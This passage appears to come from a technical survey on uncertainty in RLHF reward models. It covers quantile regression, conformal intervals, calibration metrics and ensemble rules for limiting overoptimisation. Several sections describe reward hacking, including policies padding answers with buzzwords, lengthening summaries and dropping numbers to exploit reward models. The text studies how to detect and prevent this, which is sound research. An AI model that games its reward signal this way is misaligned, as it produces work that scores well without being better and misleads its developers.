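Put the thresholds at 0 and 1, and suppose that half of the people who read each of two responses call it good:

| Response | Normal or better | Good | z₁ | z₂ | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The responses are equally good on average, but people disagree twice as much about the second. In practice the model doesn't solve these equations for each response. Training adds a cross-entropy loss on the three labels to the usual loss on preferences.

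The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on datasets that keep each annotator's vote. With MultiPref as training data, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for the bell-curve model without anchors and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. With HelpSteer3, the figures were 79.4%, 78.7% and between 79.9% and 83.8%. Without anchors, the bell-curve model did about as well as Bradley-Terry, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. A smaller model kept most of the anchors' benefit with half of the labels.

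These results are hard to interpret because no person supplied the anchors. Fang and colleagues scored each response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with a DeepSeek-V4 language model, then converted the scores to labels using two thresholds. Each response got only one label, which doesn't show how much people disagree about it. The model can learn a standard deviation only from how labels vary among similar responses, and this variation may reflect the limits of the model's own features. The anchors also contain information from another model that the Bradley-Terry baseline never received, so some of the gain in accuracy may not come from modeling variance. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the MultiPref model with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%.

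### Learning the spread from ratings

Full ratings fix the scale as anchors do, but in more detail. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained URM on HelpSteer2's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. URM is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an added head that outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation for each quality. The reward is a weighted sum of the qualities, and the aleatoric uncertainty is the sum of their variances. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the researchers trained three such models and took the largest difference between their rewards.

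They tried two losses. The maximum likelihood loss for a rating R is, up to a constant,

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

If similar responses get ratings of 2 and 4 equally often, this loss is lowest at μ = 3 and s = 1, which describes the ratings correctly. The alternative draws a random reward from the predicted curve and takes its squared distance from the rating. The average of that distance is

(R − μ)² + s²,

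which is lowest at s = 0 for any set of ratings. Training with this loss pushes the standard deviation towards zero however much people disagree.

Lou and colleagues started from two existing reward models, and the resulting scores on RewardBench were as follows:

| Version | Starting from Skywork | Starting from FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Head with a mean only | 92.0 | 88.3 |
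| Mean and spread, random draws | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Mean and spread, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The version with random draws ranked responses best, perhaps because the added noise limited overfitting. The version whose loss favours an accurate spread did slightly worse than a head with no spread. Most of the improvement over FsfairX came from training on HelpSteer2, which Skywork's developers had already used.

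A bell curve also can't describe ratings that split into two groups, with some raters giving a response 1 and the others giving it 9. Quantile regression can, because it predicts several quantiles of the distribution without assuming a shape. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. A model learns the quantile at level τ by minimizing the pinball loss, which is τ times the amount by which a rating exceeds the prediction, or 1 − τ times the amount by which it falls short.

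Suppose three people rate a response 1, 2 and 6. The total loss for three possible predictions is:

| Prediction | Loss at the 10% level | Loss at the 50% level | Loss at the 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.6** | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | **2.5** | 3.7 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 4.5 | **0.9** |

At the 90% level, a prediction of 2 has a loss of 0.9 × 4 for the rating of 6 and 0.1 × 1 for the rating of 1, or 3.7 in total. Predicting well below the high rating adds a large loss, so the best prediction is 6. At the 10% level the best prediction is 1, and at the 50% level it is the median, 2.

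*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applies this loss to 19 rated attributes from eight datasets. For each attribute, 19 linear models predict the quantiles from 5% to 95%, using embeddings from a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. Another network assigns each attribute a weight based on the prompt. Each quantile of the final reward is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at the same level. This treats a response that does unusually badly on one attribute as doing unusually badly on all of them, so it exaggerates the spread if the attributes vary independently.

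The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied the embeddings. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8, so most of the gain came from the rated attributes rather than the quantiles.

Dorka also trained a policy on a reward that penalises low quantiles heavily. Its responses had higher low quantiles than those of a policy trained on the average reward, and a similar average. But Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find fewer of the responses terrible.

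### From quantiles to intervals

A predicted 5% quantile is only an estimate, and far more than 5% of ratings may fall below it. Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking the predictions against ratings the model hasn't trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes UARM, a four-step method that combines conformal prediction with quantile regression to produce a prediction interval for each response.

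1. **Predict quantiles.** The reward model learns evenly spaced quantiles with the pinball loss, and the median serves as the reward. Suppose its quantiles for one response, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, are 1.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.2, 3.6 and 5.0. They form five slices, each with an estimated 20% chance of containing the rating.
2. **Compute conformity scores.** The researchers hold out 20% of the training data as a calibration set. For each response in it, they find the narrowest block of one slice, of two neighbouring slices, and so on. The conformity score is the smallest number of slices whose narrowest block contains the actual rating.
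3. **Set the threshold.** They sort the n calibration scores. For 90% intervals, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration responses, that is the 90th smallest score.
4. **Form the interval.** A new response gets its narrowest block with that many slices.

For the response in step 1, the narrowest blocks are:

| Slices | Narrowest block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 to 3.2 |
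| 2 | 3.0 to 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 to 5.0 |

If this response were in the calibration set and its actual rating were 2.8, its conformity score would be 3. If it were a new response and the threshold were 4, its interval would run from 2.5 to 5.0. The model's quantiles imply an 80% chance that this interval contains the rating, but the calibration data show that intervals of four slices contain the rating at least 90% of the time.

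The proof of this guarantee assumes that the new response and the 99 calibration responses are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred is equally likely. The new response's conformity score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it is no larger than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score, and the interval contains the rating. Ties can only raise the probability. The proof works even if the quantiles are badly wrong, though the intervals may then be too wide to be useful.

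The last step of the proof requires each larger block to contain the smaller ones, and UARM's construction doesn't ensure this when people disagree sharply about a response. Suppose the quantiles are 1.0, 1.1, 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6. The narrowest single slice runs from 1.0 to 1.1, but the narrowest pair runs from 5.0 to 5.4 or from 5.2 to 5.6. A rating of 1.05 has a conformity score of 1, yet the two-slice interval doesn't contain it. Pan and colleagues assume distributions with a single peak elsewhere in the paper but not for this theorem. Joining all the blocks up to the threshold would repair the proof but widen the intervals.

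### Average coverage and coverage for each response

The proof guarantees only marginal coverage, the share of all responses whose intervals contain the rating, so coverage can differ widely between groups. Suppose 90% of the calibration responses are plain answers, whose intervals contain the rating 95% of the time, and the other 10% are full of bold type and buzzwords, whose intervals contain it only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, the guaranteed level.

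Conditional coverage would require 90% coverage for every individual prompt and response. Pan and colleagues prove that UARM approaches this as the calibration set grows, but only if the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and each distribution has a single peak. The first condition assumes most of the result, since a model with correct quantiles would measure the uncertainty of each rating correctly without any calibration.

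The researchers tested whether the width of an interval predicts error. They ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty and measured R² on the least uncertain half. For an ordinary reward model, they chose half of the responses at random.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, random half | Ensemble | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
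| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM's lead over the best alternative is small in R². Its lead in mean squared error is also small on HelpSteer (0.387 against 0.396) but larger on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.013 against 0.042). Squared error is the safer comparison because each method selects its own half, and R² also depends on how much the ratings in that half vary. Neither measure can distinguish better uncertainty estimates from better predictions, and the comparison doesn't include how often the 90% intervals contained the rating.

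According to the abstract, giving uncertain rewards less weight in GRPO also reduces reward hacking, but the experiments involve no policy training.

### When the policy changes the responses

Training the policy changes its responses, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. In the example above, suppose the reward model overrates bold type and buzzwords, and the policy learns to use them in 80% of its answers. Even if coverage within each group stays the same, the intervals now contain the rating only 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45% = 55% of the time, while the reward model still reports them as 90% intervals. Intervals with true conditional coverage would still contain the rating 90% of the time after this change in the mix, but the calibration set can't guarantee that coverage, and it may contain no examples of a style that the policy develops during training.

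The 90% guarantee applies only to a response chosen at random, so selection weakens it even without any change in style. Suppose the policy writes sixteen responses, and each has an independent 5% chance that its true reward lies below its interval. There is a 56% chance that at least one is overrated this badly, and such a response is more likely than the others to be selected (the winner's curse).

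Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during training could make the intervals unreliable, and leave recalibration during training to future work. A developer could collect ratings of the policy's current responses and recompute the threshold from them. That would restore the average guarantee for a random response from the current policy, but each further round of training would require new ratings.

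## Testing whether the stated uncertainty is right

Conformal intervals come with a guarantee, at least for responses like those in the calibration set. Most other uncertainty estimates come with none, so developers have to check them against people's choices. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The developer sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, then compares the average prediction in each bin with how often people made the predicted choice:

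ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

Suppose a reward model predicts 100 comparisons. In 60 of them, it gives its favoured response a 70% chance of being chosen, and people choose that response 39 times, or 65%. In the other 40, it gives its favoured response a 90% chance, and people choose that response 30 times, or 75%. The gaps are 5 and 15 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

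### Calibrated but useless

*RewardUQ* counts every pair of responses in both orders, so the response listed first wins exactly half the time. A model that always predicts 50% therefore has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though its predictions give a developer no information about which response people prefer.

Tests of calibration therefore also need to measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. A common choice is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence does not separate right from wrong predictions at all and 1 if it separates them perfectly. In the example, with 69 right predictions and 31 wrong ones, it is only 0.56. Pan and colleagues' scores on the least uncertain half of responses serve a similar purpose.

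A developer could remove the calibration error in the example by replacing every 70% with 65% and every 90% with 75%. The AUROC would stay the same because the order of the predictions doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that this holds for any adjustment that preserves the order.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted choice happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

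| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.222 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.56 | 0.212 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) compare models by the Brier score and log loss in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They also report ECE, but don't use it to decide which model is better.

A low ECE is also easy to obtain on familiar data. Temperature scaling multiplies every reward gap by one fitted number, and Platt scaling also adds a fitted constant. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of an AI judge from 0.14 to 0.03. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.76% for a reward model, after fitting Platt scaling on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half. This result shows that a simple adjustment works on that benchmark, but doesn't establish that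 it would work on other data.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, perhaps because a small error there makes the whole response wrong.

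### RewardUQ's measures

ECE tests a single stated probability, but an uncertainty-aware reward model also gives a margin around each score. *RewardUQ* turns these margins into bounds on the preference probability:

lower bound = σ(lowest plausible r(A) − highest plausible r(B))

upper bound = σ(highest plausible r(A) − lowest plausible r(B)).

Suppose A scores 2 ± 0.4 and B scores 1 ± 0.3. The gap is between 0.3 and 1.7, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is between 57% and 85%. Under the framework, this prediction counts as confident because the two score ranges don't overlap. With margins of 0.6 on both scores, the probability would be between 45% and 90%, and the prediction would count as unconfident.

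The bound calibration error works like ECE but counts only violations of the bounds. If a bin's lower bounds average 57% and people choose A 50% of the time, the bin's error is 7 points. If they choose A 60% of the time, the error is zero. Bounds of 0% and 100% can never be violated, so *RewardUQ* also reports two rates that depend on the width of the margins. These are the shares of all pairs on which the model is confident and right (the confident-true rate) and confident and wrong (the confident-false rate).

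These bounds combine the worst cases for both scores, so they can overstate the uncertainty in the gap between them. In the earlier Bayesian example, the scores of two responses that both cited a source had uncertainties of about 0.5 each, but the gap between them had an uncertainty of only 0.1. *RewardUQ* would add the two margins and treat the gap as ten times as uncertain.

A ranking score combines the rates. Write T and F for the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF for the confident ones among them:

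score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

With α = 0, the score compares the share of right predictions that are confident with the share of wrong ones that are. With α = 1, it is the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2. For three invented models tested on 100 pairs, the scores are:

| Model | Right (confident) | Wrong (confident) | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
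| Accurate, with margins | 80 (40) | 20 (5) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Less accurate, with margins | 60 (30) | 40 (10) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Accurate, no margins | 80 (80) | 20 (20) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At the chosen setting, the model with no margins gets the highest score. *RewardUQ* limits this risk by first looking for training settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01. But a model without margins has a bound error of half its ECE, so it would still pass if its ECE were below 0.02.

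### What the comparison found

*RewardUQ* compared an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers tested the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computing power. The training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 pairs, a Skywork set with 77,000, and a Tulu 3 set with 273,000. All tests used RewardBench.

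The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that freeze the backbone did very well when they started from a Skywork model, but when they started from a plain Qwen3 model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the backbone. Most earlier studies started from plain language models, so they probably understated how well methods with a frozen backbone can perform.

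Calibration differed less. ECE usually stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, but the head ensemble's bound error rose sharply with the 32-billion-parameter model.

Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. The evidence for this is mixed. Their calibration plots show the smaller of two models as slightly overconfident in its confident predictions, and the confident-false rate fell with size, though more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. The ranking score's penalty can rise even when confident errors become rarer. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and confident errors fall from 5 to 4 per 100 pairs, the share of errors that are confident rises from 25% to 40%, and the penalty at α = 0.2 rises slightly.

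The researchers also chose how wide to make the margins, using two standard deviations for the head ensemble and dropout, and half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. Other multipliers would change every confident rate without changing the uncertainty estimates. The researchers trained no policies, so that they could assess the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. The study therefore can't show whether a higher ranking score leads to a better policy.

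### One label per pair

A single label doesn't show what share of people prefer each response in a pair, so a developer can check a prediction of 70% only by pooling it with other predictions. Pooling hides errors that cancel. Suppose that 95% of people prefer the response the model scores higher on half of the pairs, and only 45% do on the other half. A model that predicts 70% for every pair has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, although every prediction is off by 25 points.

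The Brier score detects the difference even with one label per pair. It averages 0.21 for the model that always predicts 70%, and 0.15 for one that predicts 95% and 45% for the right pairs. It can't show how much room for improvement remains, because a score of 0.15 could come from a perfect model of divisive pairs or a poor model of easy ones. Several labels per pair would help, but ten labels still leave a standard error of about 14 points on a 70% preference. Gleave and Irving used their oracle reward model to get around this problem.

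### Majority votes and soft labels

The Brier score works here because overstating or understating a probability never pays. If the true preference is p and the model states q, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at q = p. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Log loss, the cross-entropy used in training, is another. The average absolute error is not. With a true preference of 70%, it is 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a false 100%, so it rewards overconfidence.

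A proper scoring rule still favors the wrong probabilities if the labels don't measure what the model is meant to predict. Many datasets keep only the majority vote, which exaggerates agreement. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority of a five-person panel will choose A 68% of the time. If 80% prefer A, the figure is 94%. A model that matches these panel rates exactly will be overconfident about what one person wants. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers. It cites skin-disease data on which prediction sets calibrated to majority-vote labels fell up to 10% short of their target coverage of doctors' opinions.

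Soft labels preserve how annotators split between two responses. If 51% of annotators choose A, the label is 0.51 and the best reward gap is 0.04. If 99% choose A, the label is 0.99 and the best gap is 4.6. With majority votes, both labels are 1 and training keeps widening both gaps. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains reward models on these fractions with a squared error, notes that any proper loss would work, and evaluates the models by how closely their predictions match the fractions.

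Soft labels need several annotators per pair, and they correct only the training target. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on every annotator's vote, but it still could not identify which pairs annotators disagreed on.

### Confidence intervals when annotators differ

Uncertainty about the rewards also depends on who gave the labels. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun derive confidence intervals for their model in which each annotator has a multiplier m that depends on traits such as age and familiarity with language models:

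P(A preferred to B) = σ(m · (r(A) − r(B))).

The method fixes the coefficient of one trait, because otherwise the rewards could be scaled up and the multipliers scaled down without changing the predictions. Training alternates between a small step on the reward weights and one on the multiplier weights. The 95% interval for a reward is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. As with the Bayesian head, the standard error is smaller in directions that the comparisons cover well, but each comparison now counts in proportion to the square of its multiplier, so a label from someone who chooses almost at random adds almost no certainty. The formula also widens the interval to account for uncertainty in the estimated multipliers.

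In simulations, where the researchers knew the true rewards, the intervals at four test points contained the true value 92–94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600. But the simulated reward had only three features, and the fitted model had the correct form. The application to real data used 2,048 features and 42,306 pairs, which the researchers built from 1,500 people's ratings in PRISM. Many pairs therefore share an annotator or even a rating, but the theory treats all pairs as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

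Two answers to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe scored 1.445 and −0.101. The interval for the difference ran from 0.38 to 2.71, which excludes zero, so the method ranked the first answer higher. That answer gave a recipe for a Bloody Maria, made with tequila instead of vodka, and the other went on to include unrelated messages. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, with an interval from −1.14 to 1.18, which includes zero, so the method treated them as tied. One of the reviews wrongly named Will Smith as the lead of *Alita: Battle Angel*, playing a character called James Cameron. The intervals measure uncertainty about the weights and can't correct for features that miss a factual error.

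Another weakness of the intervals for differences is that they may be much too wide for similar answers. Both rewards use the same estimated weights, so errors that the answers share should cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. The researchers instead treat the errors in the two rewards as independent because two different language models wrote the answers.

Choosing the answer with the highest lower bound, instead of the highest estimate, gave modest gains. With 128 answers per prompt, a separate reward model gave the chosen answers an average score of 249.7, compared with 244.3 for ordinary best-of-N selection. Across four selection rules and five values of N, selecting by the lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With the plain rule, both methods scored about 50 points lower at 128 answers than at 40, so the intervals did not prevent overoptimisation.

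### When the responses change

A benchmark contains responses collected in advance, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Reward models can fail even when moved to another fixed dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on a weaker model's labels could look successful on their own dataset and fail on others.

Their study measured accuracy, whereas Afrin and Shihab tested calibration. They asked 13 AI judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight areas including mathematics, code and summarisation. They fitted an adjustment to these probabilities in one area and applied it in another. Platt scaling fitted in the old area did harm in 34% of transfers, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new area did harm in 9%. A change in the share of correct answers only weakly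 predicted this harm.

They also prove that labels from the new area are necessary without further assumptions. Suppose answers in that area are correct 75% of the time in one case and 25% in another, but look identical in both. The average predicted chance of being correct must then be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on a policy's own answers during training. They built a judge from a 27-billion-parameter model, calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and then froze it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps, using the judge's stated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Over 25,600 answers, the judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same underlying model's ordinary word probabilities. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below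 the true accuracy throughout training, with no sign that the policy was increasingly exploiting the judge.

The judge's calibration did not hold on harder problems. When the researchers trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

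This evidence is encouraging, but the test was narrow. The researchers were evaluating their own judge, the training was short, and an answer key showed whether each answer was correct. Preferences have no answer key, so a similar test of an ordinary reward model would need people to compare new responses throughout training.

Developers can reuse old labels by reweighting them. In the earlier example, responses full of buzzwords made up 10% of the calibration set but 80% of the trained policy's output. Weighting each of these responses by 8 and each plain response by 0.22 makes the calibration set match the new mix. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) recompute such weights during training, using a classifier that learns to tell old responses from new ones. They point out that Pan and colleagues' intervals include no explicit correction of this kind.

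Reweighting can't help if the calibration set contains no responses of the new kind. The weights are also hard to estimate. Afrin and Shihab's weights, which were based on the wording of the questions, worked in constructed tests but not between real subject areas. Lee and colleagues' version compares responses by features of an AI judge's assessment, and assumes that responses with the same features are about equally good before and after training. That assumption fails if the policy learns to get the same assessment with worse answers, and the old labels wouldn't show this.

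## Training a policy on uncertain rewards

An uncertainty estimate has no effect on a policy until the developer decides how it should change the reward. Suppose ten reward models score a response, and eight give it 2 while two give it −2. PPO, GRPO and best-of-N selection all need a single number. The average is 1.2, which makes the response look fairly good, but the two low scores may reflect a real fault.

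### Three rules for combining an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward:

mean rule: μ, the average score

minimum rule: the lowest score

variance rule: μ − λ · v

Here v is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example v is 2.56, so the rules give 1.2, −2 and −0.08, the last with λ = 0.5.

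The mean rule partly cancels errors that differ between members, but it isn't pessimistic. A single member that overrates a response by 20 still raises the average of ten by 2. The minimum rule prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. It has no setting to tune, but it lowers scores more as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.5 below.

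The variance rule uses all the scores, but the right λ depends on the reward scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a λ that works for one ensemble can be far too large for another.

### One formula that contains all three

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from one idea. Imagine an opponent who wants the response to look bad and can give some ensemble members more weight than others. The opponent chooses weights q₁, …, q_K that add up to 1, and pays β times the KL divergence between these weights and equal ones. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

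lowest value of Σ qₖrₖ + β · Σ qₖ log(K · qₖ).

To find it, write S for the sum of exp(−rₖ/β) over all members, and let wₖ = exp(−rₖ/β)/S. These numbers also add up to 1, and rₖ = −β log wₖ − β log S. Substituting this into the total gives

β · KL(q ‖ w) − β log(S/K).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when q equals w. The opponent's best choice is therefore q = w, which leaves

pessimistic reward = −β · log(average of exp(−rₖ/β)).

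In the example with β = 1, the opponent gives the two low scores 93% of the weight instead of 20%. This lowers the weighted average to −1.73 and adds a penalty of 1.27, for a total of −0.46.

If β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them nearly equal, and the formula approaches the mean rule. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, which gives the minimum rule. For values in between, expanding the logarithm gives μ − v/(2β) plus further terms that depend on the shape of the distribution. Those terms vanish for a normal distribution, so the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) is exact in that case.

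Eight scores of 2 and two of −2 do not form a bell curve, and the approximation fails when β is small:

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

The last value is lower than every member's score, so no weighting of the ensemble could produce it. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with an ensemble in which eight members score a response favorably and two score it unfavorably. Their variance estimate divides by K − 1 instead of K, which would give −4.49.

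They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. A few scores give little information about the shape of a distribution, and the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. The variance estimate is also unreliable. With five members, its typical error is about 71% of the true value.

The formula also uses β for two penalties that a developer could set separately. One is the usual RLHF penalty for moving the policy away from the reference model, and the other is the opponent's penalty for changing the weights. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both, for simplicity. In one PPO experiment, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that gave most of their methods the best results, the formula would set λ to 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for poor calibration, which would explain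 part of such a difference.

Changing the signs gives an optimistic counterpart:

optimistic reward = +β · log(average of exp(rₖ/β)).

This formula comes from averaging over policies instead of guarding against an opponent. If the true reward were rₖ, the best policy would multiply each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(rₖ/β). Averaging that factor over the ensemble and converting it back into a reward gives the formula. Because the exponential grows quickly, high scores dominate the average, and uncertainty now raises the reward. In the example with β = 1, the result is 1.78. For a bell curve, it is μ + v/(2β).

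Hahami and colleagues describe this as the Bayesian answer when robustness is not a concern. In policy training, it would worsen the winner's curse by adding a bonus to the responses the ensemble is most likely to have overrated.

### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in 2023 with Gao and colleagues' method, in which a large gold reward model stands in for people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, the researchers mislabeled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between annotators.

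With best-of-N selection among up to 12,500 responses, the mean, minimum and variance rules all beat a single reward model. The final gold score was about 30% higher with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean rule overoptimised with noisy labels.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules only reduced it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

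The ensemble's disagreement during training suggests why the variance rule helped. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule, as the policy moved towards responses that some members overrated, but by only about 20% under the variance rule. Ensembles of four or five members did clearly better than ensembles of three.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. To test Gleave and Irving's view that a shared pretrained model keeps ensemble members too similar, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

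The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in which responses they selected. Two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining as the one that selected a response also tended to overrate it, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower.

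The researchers then built ensembles of five that shared their pretraining and ensembles of five that did not. The table shows how often the best of several summaries beat one from the original policy, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90.0% |

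Pretraining the reward models separately more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. In PPO, the larger model's scores eventually fell for many policies trained on single reward models, and often for those trained on ensembles with shared pretraining. They fell least often with separate pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have made the same mistakes. PaLM 2, a separate language model, detected more reward hacking.

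The choice between the rules mattered less in Eisenstein and colleagues' study than in Coste and colleagues' study. The mean rule was usually at or near the top, and the minimum rule was worst overall, although the cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on Reddit summaries. One likely reason the choice mattered less is that Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 responses, while Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500. A larger pool is more likely to contain a response that one ensemble member greatly overrates.

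### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the trained policies' behaviour that the ensembles had failed to prevent. They found five:

- Chat answers took the form of lists about half the time, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries copied from the original post also doubled.
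- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- The same news summaries left out most of their numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

These changes appeared even with separately pretrained members, because all the members scored them as improvements. In the preference data, for example, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Every member learned to favor length, and the policy produced summaries far longer than those annotators had seen. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the members of an ensemble tend to give different scores in borderline cases, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. They suspect that Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness.

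A simple calculation shows what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose each reward model's error has two independent parts, one that all members share and one of its own, each with a standard deviation of 1:

| Members | Standard deviation of the average's error | Typical disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | cannot be measured |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

Averaging the members' predictions removes their separate errors and leaves the shared error. The disagreement between members reflects only the separate errors, so it would still be 1 if the shared error were ten times as large.

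Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as the number of reward models n grows, the quality of a policy trained on their average approaches that of a policy trained on the average of infinitely many such models. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' errors average out to zero, the limit is the policy that the true reward would produce. Adding more models doesn't remove a bias they all share, so the policy still learns it.

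A weak KL penalty amplifies this bias, as it does any other error in the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments with ensembles, and the theorem covers only the mean rule.

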